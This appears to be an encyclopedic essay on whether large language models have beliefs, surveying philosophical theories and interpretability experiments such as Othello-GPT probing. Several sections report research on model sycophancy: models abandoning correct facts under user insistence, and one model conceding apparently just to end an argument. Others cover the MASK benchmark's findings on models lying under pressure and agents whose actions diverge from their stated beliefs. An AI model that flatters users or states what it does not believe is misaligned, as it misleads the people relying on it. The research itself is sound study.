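# Whether large language models have beliefs

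## What the question asks

People who use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, soon start saying that a model "thinks" or "believes" something. Whether this is ever literally true is disputed. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a spectrum of views. At one end, some hold that crediting a model with beliefs is a category error. At the other, some hold that models have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Others fall in between and treat such talk as a useful fiction.

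Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Spain and it answers "Madrid". The user then asks for a week's itinerary starting in the capital, and the model starts it in Madrid. Later the user insists, without offering any evidence, that the capital is Barcelona, and after a few rounds the model agrees. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) reports that some models did this when told that friends ought to trust each other. Did the model believe, at the start, that Madrid was the capital? The itinerary is a reason to think so, since the model used the fact without being reminded of it. But its later agreement is a reason to think it did not, since people do not usually give up such a basic belief to please a friend.

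### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones, written P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). After "The capital of Spain is", a good model gives "Madrid" a high probability. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, by comparing its predictions with what actually came next and adjusting the weights a little each time to reduce the error.

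A language model trained only to predict the next token can continue text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its replies. This stage, called post-training, pushes it towards helpful and accurate answers.

Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. Its activations, the numbers its units compute as they process a text, change with the text. Besides the weights, the model can draw only on its context, which consists of the conversation so far, including its own replies, and any instructions the developer has placed before it. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers call the picking step sampling because it usually involves chance, so one model can give two different answers to the same question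 in the same context. When the model in the example switches its answer from Madrid to Barcelona, its context has changed but its weights have not.

Many models now also run as agents. A surrounding program passes the model's output to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and adds the results to the context, repeating this until the task is finished. An agent could buy the ticket to Madrid as well as recommend it.

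Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot believe anything. Post-training optimises the model for other things, and the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Their point removes one argument that models lack beliefs, but it does not show that models have them.

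### Belief and its neighbours

To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, whether or not one is thinking of it at the moment. Belief differs from assertion, since liars assert things they don't believe and people never state most of what they believe. So when a model prints "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", the output alone doesn't show whether the model takes that to be true. Sokol and colleagues use "endorsement" to mean only that a model's output presents a proposition as true, so as not to assume the intentions and knowledge behind a human assertion.

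On nearly every philosophical account, knowing something requires a true, well-supported belief. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) nevertheless find it too quick to argue that models have beliefs because they know, for example, that Madrid is the capital of Spain. People can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow only carries this information and doesn't know it. The same may be true of a model from which people learn geography. An early paper, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), makes this distinction by describing its subject as the beliefs *of* language models, where related work had studied the knowledge *in* them. Beliefs also don't have to be accurate, so a model that sincerely took Barcelona to be the capital would have a false belief.

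Sceptics often start by distinguishing storing information from believing it. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) allows that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, but so does an encyclopedia, which does not literally know or believe any of it. Shanahan separates the bare model, which only produces likely continuations of text, from the whole system around it. He considers it at least not a category error to speak of the whole system's beliefs, but he denied that the simple question-answering systems of the time had any, because they could not check their words against the world and correct themselves.

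Beliefs differ from mere information partly because they are subject to a standard of correctness. Hofweber and colleagues illustrate this by comparing belief with imagination. Someone who is not head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without any error, but believing it would be defective simply because it is false. If a state inside a model exists only to improve predictions of text, it serves its purpose whenever the predictions are good, whether or not the state is true. Hofweber and colleagues think that post-training that rewards truthful answers can supply the missing standard, so two models with similar stores of facts might differ in whether they believe any of them.

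Credence is degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) gives the example of a credence of 0.25 in rain today, which means treating rain as a one-in-four chance. The probabilities a language model computes at every step attach to tokens, so they shouldn't be mistaken for credences. After "The capital of Spain is", a model might give 0.8 to "Madrid" and spread the rest over words like "a" and "located", which begin other good sentences, so the remaining 0.2 doesn't indicate doubt about Spain's capital. One can instead ask the model for a number, but Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that this is also unreliable, because sampling adds noise to the reply. More recent evidence is more favourable to the method. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*,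 used a model's answers to many differently phrased prompts about the same case to predict its remaining answers and decisions. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

People also believe many things they are not thinking about. Chalmers still believes that Paris is the capital of France when he is asleep. Philosophers call such lasting beliefs dispositional, and those active at a given moment occurrent. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode the lasting attitudes and the activations the active ones. The model's lasting belief about Madrid would then persist between conversations, when nothing is running, and the active one would come and go as the model composed the itinerary. The match is imperfect. If the user mentions that her flight lands on Tuesday, the weights don't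 store that fact, but it remains available throughout the conversation because it is in the text.

The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that people don't really believe something if they are unable to revise it in response to strong contrary evidence, and nothing a user types can revise a model's weights. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that models do learn from their context. For example, a model that has just read the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi will often do better at giving Marie Curie's. They concede, though, that Helton's argument might leave models in the odd position of having active beliefs that respond to evidence but no lasting beliefs.

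Having beliefs is different from understanding other people's beliefs, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Millière and Buckner count theory-of-mind tests among those on which the best models do as well as humans. If a model correctly predicted that a traveller who thinks Barcelona is Spain's capital will look for the Spanish parliament there, that success alone would not settle whether the model itself takes anything to be true.

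The other is consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some theories count dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, so anyone who accepts such a theory has to address both questions together. On other theories, belief depends only on behaviour or on what internal states do. Chalmers also suggests avoiding the problem by defining a state that guides action as belief does and leaving experience out of the definition, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel does with "belief*". We can therefore ask the question about Madrid without first settling the one about consciousness.

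### Five failures that go by one name

Sceptics often object that models are too incoherent to believe anything. The objection is serious because attributing a belief to an agent is supposed to let an observer infer one piece of its behaviour from another. Wilder observes in a blog post that an agent cannot really be described as holding beliefs if its responses to one situation reveal nothing about its responses to another. But "incoherent" can refer to at least five failures, and a model can have one without the others.

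A model contradicts itself most plainly when it affirms, in a single reply, both that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that it is not. Opposite answers given at different times are harder to judge, because a person who changes her mind has not contradicted herself, and neither have two people who disagree. Whether opposite answers in separate conversations count as a contradiction depends on whether the same believer gave both.

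A model is sensitive to wording if its answer changes when a question is rephrased without changing its meaning. Smolin and Wilder measured a subtle form of this by giving models the same decision in three ways: as a probability threshold for acting, as the costs of the two possible mistakes, and as a bet to accept or refuse. A bet that wins r points if an event happens and loses one point if it does not is worth taking when the event's probability p satisfies p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(r + 1). At r = 2, the bet is equivalent to a threshold of one third, or to a missed case costing twice as much as a false alarm. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision came as a bet. Such differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models, and Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion might explain those that remain.

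In the Barcelona example, the model yields to pressure, since the user adds insistence but no evidence. Yielding can look like a loss of information, and Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, found a way to distinguish the two. They put factual questions to small open models in two wordings and kept only those that a model answered correctly both times, which screens out much of the sensitivity to wording. They then contradicted the right answer, asserted a false one, repeated it, and finally invoked an authority. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 adopted the false answer in 300 of 313 cases. In a follow-up on 46 such cases, they asked the question again with the final wording held constant. The model was right 16 times with the whole argument still in the context, and 42 times with only a neutral opening exchange in its place. So the model had mostly retained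 the facts, but the argument in the context interfered with its answers. Other models behaved differently. One DeepSeek model gave in on 62 of 67 questions, then answered all 62 correctly when they came up again in the same conversation, which looks more like saying whatever would end the argument than a change of belief.

A model's credences can also break the laws of probability. Spain has one capital, so credences in Madrid and in Barcelona should not add up to more than 1. Suppose a model reports 0.9 for Madrid and 0.3 for Barcelona, and would pay up to those prices for bets that return 1 if the city is the capital. It would spend 1.2 on the two bets and get back at most 1. Each credence might be defensible alone, but the two are inconsistent together, and this can happen in a model that never contradicts itself in words.

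The remaining failure is a mismatch between what a model says and what it does. A model has this fault if it calls Madrid the capital but books a hotel in Barcelona when the user asks for one in the capital. It also has this fault if it puts an event at 60 per cent but turns down a bet at two to one, which is worth taking at any probability above 33 per cent. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, look for a less visible version. If a model's stated belief reflects all the information it acts on, its actions should carry no further information about the truth. Suppose it states the same probability of kidney disease for every patient in a group, yet orders tests more often for those who turn out to be ill. Its choices must then draw on information that the stated figure leaves out. Wilder reports that strong models come close to meeting this condition,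 but only on simple tasks with a single unknown and few possible actions.

Strictly, coherence is how well a system's beliefs, credences and actions fit together at a given time. Sensitivity to wording and yielding to pressure fit better under stability, which is how well a belief persists through rewording, time and pressure that brings no new evidence. The distinction matters in the Madrid example, where the model's answer and its itinerary were consistent with each other until the user started pushing.

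### Why the answer matters

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons to care whether models have beliefs and desires. The first is that people explain one another in these terms, and it is worth finding out whether the terms also explain models or are at best an elaborate metaphor. The second is moral status. On one important view, to be harmed is to have one's desires frustrated, and many theories hold that a system has both beliefs and desires or neither. A system with neither could not be harmed in this way. Moral status may also require consciousness. The third reason is safety, since worries about AI systems that pursue goals at odds with humanity's usually assume that the systems have goals and some view of how to reach them. Chalmers adds that the kind of attitude matters greatly here, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war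 as its goal.

The answer matters for testing whether models lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made to get someone to accept it as true. To find the belief, they ask about the same fact several times without pressure and look for consistent answers. They also expect a model to act on its beliefs, so one that believes Paris is the capital of France should send a traveller there when asked the way to the capital. They then give the model a reason to say something false and compare its answer with the belief they found. None of the models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, was plainly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. If a model's unpressured answers are inconsistent, the test records "no belief" and does not count a lie.

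In the Barcelona example, if the model still believed Madrid was the capital when it gave in, it said something it believed to be false, and it may have lied to please the user. If it had come to believe Barcelona was the capital, it changed its mind for a bad reason. If it never believed anything about Spain, it neither lied nor changed its mind, and a lie detector would have no belief to detect.

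## Belief as a pattern in speech and action

Whether there was a belief for a lie detector to find depends on what a belief is. According to one family of theories, belief is a pattern in what a system says and does, and the machinery underneath matters only because something has to produce the pattern. On these theories, a model believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain if it talks, infers and plans enough like someone who believes it. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, calls such theories superficialist, which he does not mean as a criticism. He imagines an alien whose insides are as unlike ours as possible, but who recoils from pictures of plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He suggests that most people would find it natural to say the alien believes plaid dungarees are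 hideous. A creature with a brain just like ours but none of these tendencies would not seem to believe it.

### Interpretationism and dispositionalism

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and explain its behaviour as roughly rational. Its best-known defender was Daniel Dennett, whose version Frankish (2024) sets out in *What are large language models doing?* An observer can predict a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics, from what its makers designed it to do, or by working out what it ought to believe and want and assuming that it will act sensibly on that. Dennett called the last approach the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer can't trace its circuits, and knowing its purpose doesn't reveal its next move, so the player has to ask whether it wants the bishop or expects a trade of queen for knight. For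 Dennett, anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really is a believer. He added a rule against attributing too much to a system. It may help to treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something steady, but it can't tell a room from anything else, so the rule excludes crediting it with beliefs about rooms.

Donald Davidson, another founder of the view, thought that having any belief requires having many others. As Cappelen and Dever (2025) note in *Going Whole Hog*, he held that a mistake is possible only against a background of widespread success. If someone were wrong about nearly everything to do with Spain, a listener would doubt that they were talking about Spain at all.

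Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, someone believes P if she is inclined to do things that would generally get her what she wants, supposing that P and the rest of her beliefs are true. She desires P if she is inclined to do things that would generally make P true, supposing that her beliefs are true. A single action therefore can't establish what someone believes without an assumption about what they want, or the reverse. A tourist on the train to Madrid may want to see the Spanish parliament and believe it is in Madrid, or may want to avoid it and believe it is in Barcelona. What the tourist does on arrival narrows the possible explanations.

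Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that beliefs and desires explain behaviour well when the explanation makes accurate predictions, covers many circumstances that can be specified independently, and makes its predictions easy to derive. An apple's "desire" to reach the ground fails because we have no independent way to tell when the apple will have it. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, replied from stock patterns. A description of its lookup table predicts its replies and blunders better than attributing beliefs to it does, so anyone it convinced for an hour that it had beliefs would be wrong.

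If a user tells a modern language model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may infer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The model's weights and training data explain these inferences in principle, but nobody could use them to predict what the model will infer. We can quickly predict most of it by assuming that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history.

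Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, infer and react in the ways typical of someone who believes it. Gilbert Ryle's classic example from 1949, which Schwitzgebel quotes in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells people that the ice is thin, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it, and is also "prone to skate warily", to shudder and to picture disasters. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert is just acting, thinking and feeling as extraverts do, whatever in the brain causes this. A disposition can fail to show for an ordinary reason. If the skater keeps quiet because he would enjoy watching the others fall in, his silence is no evidence that he thinks the ice is safe.

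Interpretationism and dispositionalism agree about most people but disagree about unusual systems. An interpretationist who cares only about predicting sensible action can ignore feelings and inner speech, but Schwitzgebel thinks they are part of what people want to know about when they ask what someone believes. A system that behaved perfectly and experienced nothing would pass Dennett's test for belief, but Schwitzgebel would consider it an in-between case at best. An interpretationist also attributes a whole package of beliefs and desires and asks whether it explains the system's behavior better than the alternatives, while a dispositionalist can take one proposition and compare the system with the profile of someone who believes it. This makes dispositionalism easier to apply to a model that is consistent on some subjects and erratic on others.

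### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel doubted that anyone would soon settle whether models are conscious, and he wanted a way to talk about them in the meantime. In a blog post, *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), he therefore proposed belief*, which leaves experience out and counts only text as behaviour. A model believes* a proposition P if it meets four conditions:

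1. When someone asks it directly about P, it consistently answers with P or something to the same effect.
2. It frequently produces P, or text that fits with P, when P bears on something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies P or professes ignorance of it, and rarely denies claims that would plainly imply P given its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply a further claim Q, and Q matters to the truth of what it is writing, it commonly states Q or something close to it, and comes to believe* Q too.

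The end of the third condition looks like a slip. A model that believes* that Paris is the capital of France should still deny that Paris is the capital of both France and Belgium, even though the second claim implies the first. In the later paper, Schwitzgebel refers instead to claims that follow *from* P. He also adds a fifth condition, that all these dispositions stay fairly stable without new evidence against P. A model fails this condition when it changes its answer for Spain's capital from Madrid to Barcelona because a user insists.

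Schwitzgebel tested the idea on GPT-4, a leading model in 2023 that is now old. He asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Manganese is element 25, so the answer is cobalt, element 27. GPT-4 said iron, element 26, and then switched without explanation to technetium, element 43. It therefore failed the condition on direct questions and didn't believe* that the element was cobalt. It also didn't believe* that the element was iron or technetium, because it didn't stick to either answer.

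GPT-4 did much better on the capital of France. When Schwitzgebel suggested that the capital was Nice, it contradicted him, as the conditions on direct questions and denials require. It also suggested other destinations for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital, which takes the kind of inference covered by the remaining conditions. Schwitzgebel concluded that it may have believed* that Paris is the capital of France. This conclusion is less firm than the one about cobalt, because a few exchanges can show that a model is inconsistent but not that it is consistent.

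In March 2025 Schwitzgebel put the cobalt question to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one reply it named iron, gave iron's atomic number as 27, listed the elements correctly and then concluded that the answer was cobalt. In other replies it was simply right or wrong. Schwitzgebel still thought that models at the time did not generally meet his conditions, but he found them very stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France. His approach replaces the question of whether a model has beliefs with the question of which propositions it believes, and the answer can change with each new model.

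### Arguments from knowledge, new names and answers

One way to argue that models have beliefs is to point to something else they seem to do that they couldn't do, or probably wouldn't do, without beliefs.

The simplest argument that models have beliefs is that they know things, and whoever knows something believes it. Hofweber and colleagues find this too quick. Their example of the tracks in the snow counts against the first premise. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) attack the second in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*. They complain that philosophers treat it as obvious and rarely argue for it, and they describe five cases in which someone seems to know something without believing it, or without definitely believing it.

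*Knowing That P Without Believing That P* takes its explanation from Ryle, who thought that "know" stands for a capacity to get things right and "believe" for a tendency. In one of Schwitzgebel's earlier examples, a forgetful driver named Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but drives towards it on each of the next two mornings. He has the information and the capacity to recall it, but lacks the tendency to act on it. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) adds four studies and concludes that philosophers shouldn't assume that knowledge requires belief.

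Survey answers can't settle what knowledge is, but the distinction between capacity and tendency fits some models well. The small Llama model that gave in under pressure but mostly kept its facts had the capacity without a dependable tendency. The objection undercuts one argument that models have beliefs, but it gives no reason to deny beliefs to a model that also has the tendency.

Lederman and Mahowald's argument is about names. They begin with a rival picture, on which a model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, passing on what people have written without any beliefs of its own. They defend this picture up to a point. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because it has the right causal link to what the author wrote. New sentences made of old words can inherit their meaning in a similar way. Newly invented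 names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald had GPT-4 choose a historical figure, make up a new name for the person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is recognisably Robespierre. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In this text, "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre.
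2. Nobody in the training text used the name for Robespierre, so the reference doesn't come from there.
3. On a standard theory of names, which goes back to Saul Kripke, introducing a name takes an intention to refer to something with it.
4. No human being's intention explains the reference.
5. So the best explanation is that the model had such an intention, and with it beliefs and desires.

They mostly defend the fourth premise. They argue that the people who rate a model's replies can't be the source of their meaning, because a model without that training could probably do the same. The builders can't be the source either, because they might have wanted the model only to measure the probabilities of sentences. The prompt's author is ruled out because a random process could have produced the same prompt. The reader is the only candidate left, but if a reader's understanding were enough,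 marks left by the wind in sand would mean something whenever they happened to look like words.

Philosophers have challenged each of the main assumptions. Some, including Mallory, Ostertag and Titus, deny that a model's text means anything, which removes the first premise. Lederman and Mahowald reply that apparent meaning is at least some evidence of real meaning, though they have some sympathy for a milder view, on which most of a model's text has meaning but its invented names don't refer. Others have begun to work out how a name could come to refer without anyone intending it. In an earlier book, Cappelen and Dever defended a subtler version of the appeal to readers, in which meaning depends on what a reader could learn from the text. This version avoids the wind counterexample, because the wind is too random to teach anyone anything. Lederman and Mahowald respond with the example of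 a frog that croaks something like "rain" only on nights before rain. The croak isn't a word, even though a listener could use it to predict rain.

They claim only that new names provide some evidence of beliefs and intentions, which seems right. The argument needs the name itself to refer, not just for a reader to be able to work out whom the description fits. Anyone who already doubts that models mean things won't accept the first premise.

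Cappelen and Dever's own argument for belief starts from a seemingly plain observation: when ChatGPT is asked for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers to varied questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and that anything that knows things believes them. They also argue that answering is a speech act and therefore an action, that actions come from intentions, and that intentions bring goals. They treat these links as matters of evidence, not definition. Answers are evidence of knowledge in the way that a knife in someone's hand beside a corpse is evidence of murder. They therefore think the argument survives even if one can imagine a mindless system that behaves just like a person. A critic would have to say what that system lacks and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

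This argument infers belief from knowledge, so Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's cases are a problem here as well. The problem is less serious, because knowledge can be evidence of belief despite some exceptions, unless models usually turn out to be exceptions. Cappelen and Dever discuss a critic, Adam, who accepts that Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They reply that people constantly find out what others know by asking them, and that refusing to do this with Claude alone, without a reason, is special pleading.

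A more radical critic denies that the model answered anything. In Shanahan's view, a simple chatbot doesn't know that a person asked the question or that a person will read the reply, so it can't intend to tell anyone anything. Cappelen and Dever point to people's excellent record of distinguishing things that have minds from things that don't. Hardly anyone thinks a pavement has beliefs, for example. But people built that record in a world where almost nothing except other people held conversations. Models learn from human writing and reproduce the signs people use to recognize minds, so the record is weak evidence that models have minds.

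### Shanahan's language game and Frankish's chat game

Shanahan's doubts about simple chatbots rest on his view of how words like "true" and "believes" are used. A bare model performs the same kind of operation when it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" as when it continues "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi". Only the people who use the model treat one result as a fact and the other as a line from a rhyme. Words like "true" and "believes" belong to a practice in which people check what they say by looking, consulting books and arguing with one another, and change their minds as a result. Shanahan calls this practice the language game of truth. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob and a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and both say Burundi. She may say that they both knew, but in Shanahan's view only Bob can fully take part in the game.

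Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, think arguments of this kind rest on a philosophical mistake, because tracking the truth can help a system achieve some other goal. A model predicting text about Africa, for instance, may predict it better by keeping track of where the countries are. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

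Frankish is more willing than Shanahan to attribute beliefs to language models, though he is nearly as reluctant to attribute anything else to them. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac had married, and it said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a reader named Sally who wanted to visit the town where her favourite author married should go there. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these replies without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. In another trial, the model said Paris. Frankish takes this as a reminder of how unreliable models can be, but he still credits ChatGPT with millions of beliefs.

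Beliefs alone don't move anyone to speak, and Frankish sees no reason to think that a model wants to inform or help people, since it has no needs that communication could serve. He proposes that it has one basic desire, to play the "chat game". The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply as a cooperative human speaker would, by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this account, ChatGPT says that Balzac married in Berdychiv because it believes this and believes that saying so is a good move. A model therefore produces text intentionally, for a reason, but this is the only kind of intentional action it performs. It doesn't assert, advise or warn. Frankish thus rejects Cappelen and Dever's starting point but still attributes beliefs to models.

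Frankish also considers whether the model's beliefs might be about sentences, so that it believes only that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good thing to print. He suspects that both interpretations would predict the same replies. If so, on his kind of theory they are two ways of describing one pattern. Many people will feel that a belief about a wedding is very different from a belief about a sentence, and that a theory of belief should distinguish them.

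### Systems that act over many steps

Shanahan and Frankish were mainly describing systems that only chat. Current agents also use tools and change their plans as results come in, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Shanahan anticipated systems that would consult outside sources and correct themselves, and he thought talk of belief would be more compelling for them, though he urged caution. A model that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the picture, and a robot of the time that could fetch a sponge on request used language in a very limited way. His basic requirement was the ability to update beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from the world. An agent does this, at least within the task, when it expects its code to work, sees a test fail and revises its diagnosis. Shanahan's remaining objection is that agents, unlike people, didn't learn language by living among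 other speakers, but he gives more reason to think this matters for human conversation than for belief.

Agents are also a problem for Frankish's account, since they act outside language and the chat game has only linguistic moves. He explains that we attribute many desires to people because their speech is part of a much larger pattern of behaviour, which a love of chatting would not predict. The same is now true of agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to get her to Madrid by Tuesday, and it compares trains, buys a ticket, finds out that the train isn't running and books another. The hypothesis that it wants to get her there on time predicts far more of this behaviour than the hypothesis that it wants to produce cooperative text. Frankish could reply that the agent still has no needs, but he accepts that a chess computer wants to play chess, and it has no needs either.

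The objection that the agent has only produced more text, and that the program around it bought the ticket, applies in much the same way to a person who buys a ticket by typing. Her typing counts as buying because it results in a purchase, and because she would try again if the payment failed. How much it matters whether the agent acts depends on the theory of belief. Schwitzgebel points out that if belief requires bodily action in the world we share, a robot might believe things but a system limited to text never could. He describes a nursing robot that goes to the drawer where it left the pills, finds that someone has moved them and asks who did it. It would be very natural to say that the robot thought the pills were there. A software agent that looks for a file in the wrong folder and then searches for it is a similar case, though it has no body.

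In a 2024 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein left open whether models have the kind of beliefs and desires that go into complex plans of action. Models acting as agents provide much more evidence on that question, although long tasks also give them more chances to act contrary to what they say.

### How good the pattern must be

Dennett requires behaviour that is reliably predictable, Schwitzgebel requires dispositions that are robustly present, and Lederman and Mahowald require an explanation that does sufficiently well, but none of them specifies a threshold. Lederman and Mahowald note that people have beliefs even though beliefs don't explain why they shiver, misspeak or remember things that never happened. Likewise, if a model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard and then says that Lu's office is in Cambridge, it can still be useful to say that the model believes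 the claim. If its other answers about Lu conflict wildly, saying so is no longer useful, and if its answers conflict like this on every subject, an interpretationist will say that it has no beliefs at all.

Schwitzgebel thinks there is no sharp line to draw, and that an attribution only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand. He compares belief to the stability of his computer, which rarely crashes except after a print job. He can call it stable when his son wants to play games on a plane, but not when a friend wants to print a dissertation. Similarly, a user who wants an itinerary can say that the model believes Madrid is the capital of Spain, while someone who needs the model to keep giving that answer when a customer repeatedly disputes it may have to say that it doesn't. These two people could agree about what the model would do in every situation, and on Schwitzgebel's view there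 may be nothing further for them to find out. Anyone who finds that hard to accept will want to look inside the model.

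## Belief as an internal representation

Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the causal role of a belief. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske are among its best-known defenders. On this view, what a system says and does is evidence about its beliefs but can mislead. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up the user's input in a giant database of all possible exchanges and printing the reply listed there. It would say that Madrid is the capital of Spain and would also start an itinerary there, but these replies would be separate database entries with no shared representation of Madrid behind them. A representationalist can therefore say that the machine has no beliefs about Madrid.

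Language models don't work like this. Millière and Buckner point out that the models write text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that they can memorise only a limited amount. To find out whether they have beliefs, a representationalist has to ask whether their internal states represent the world, and then whether any of those states functions as a belief.

### Five conditions on representation

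Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from the main theories of representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and have arisen through some kind of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, though theories differ on which conditions are required.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3 D3". Players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opposing discs it traps. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and the list of moves doesn't record its current colour. Li and colleagues never gave the model the rules or a picture of the board, yet it learned to give legal moves a high probability.

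A state carries information about something if it makes that thing more likely, as smoke does for fire. (Dretske's own, stricter definition requires certainty, given the right background conditions.) Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the model's activations alone. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square on the board as black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, so the activations carried a great deal of information about the board.

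Sceptics object that a model trained on text has had no contact with the things the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the contact can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. The objection also doesn't apply to the many models that now take in images as well as text.

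A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Othello-GPT's activations might contain only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello during its own training to reconstruct the board from them. To rule this out, researchers edited the activations so that a square the probe had classified as one colour counted as the other. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, and some of the moves it now predicted were illegal on the real board. The edited states were therefore among the causes of its behaviour. Researchers can run the same test on grammar. If they change the model's representation of "these" in "I ate these" from plural to singular, "apple" should become a likelier next word than "apples".

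Fodor also required representations to influence behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Othello-GPT meets this requirement up to a point. It predicted legal moves on boards that no real game could produce. Li and colleagues also left every game with one of the four opening moves out of its training, and it still played equally well after that opening, so it can't simply have memorised those games.

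In 2024, researchers found that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each cover a particular situation. Goldstein and Levinstein describe these as rules for getting from the board to the next move. If that is all they are, the finding doesn't undermine the claim that the model represents the board. Millière and Buckner describe the rules as part of how the model works out the board itself, and say that some of them conflict. This is a more serious challenge to the claim, because the model could then have good information about each square without a single, consistent picture of the game. They also note that nobody has found evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to play out future moves and choose between them.

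Other models reason more systematically. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small one to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where four hours after ten is two. At first it memorised the examples and did badly on new sums. After much more training it developed a general method, which places the numbers on a circle, and could do sums it had never seen. Researchers who traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, found that it answered some factual questions by combining facts it stored separately. It also used many of the same internal features for a concept whether the text was in English, French or Chinese. This is closer to what belief requires in the Madrid example, since someone who believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain can combine that with other beliefs and express it in more than one language.

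The requirement of shared structure comes from theories that compare representations to maps. On a map of Spain, the distances between the dots match the distances between the cities. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran place names through the largest model in Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. When they projected its activations onto directions that a probe had learned, the points formed a recognisable map of the world. In an earlier experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. After seeing examples only for north and east, the model could also identify south and west, so its concepts of direction seem to have been connected to one another before the test. But structure alone isn't enough to determine what a state represents, because many things share the same structure.

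Selection helps here, and it also explains how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. Theories that appeal to selection say the state represents flies, because natural selection favoured it for responding to flies, so a bee triggers it in error. If the state instead represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee" and never be mistaken. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a model's states functions in a similar way, by keeping the weights that reduce errors. Unlike mutations, the changes made in training aren't random, but they think this makes no difference to whether a state has a function.

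Millière and Buckner describe a test for such an error. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can use a probe to check whether its activations encode the subject as plural. If they do, researchers can edit the activations to encode it as singular. If the model then writes a singular verb, it had probably misrepresented the subject.

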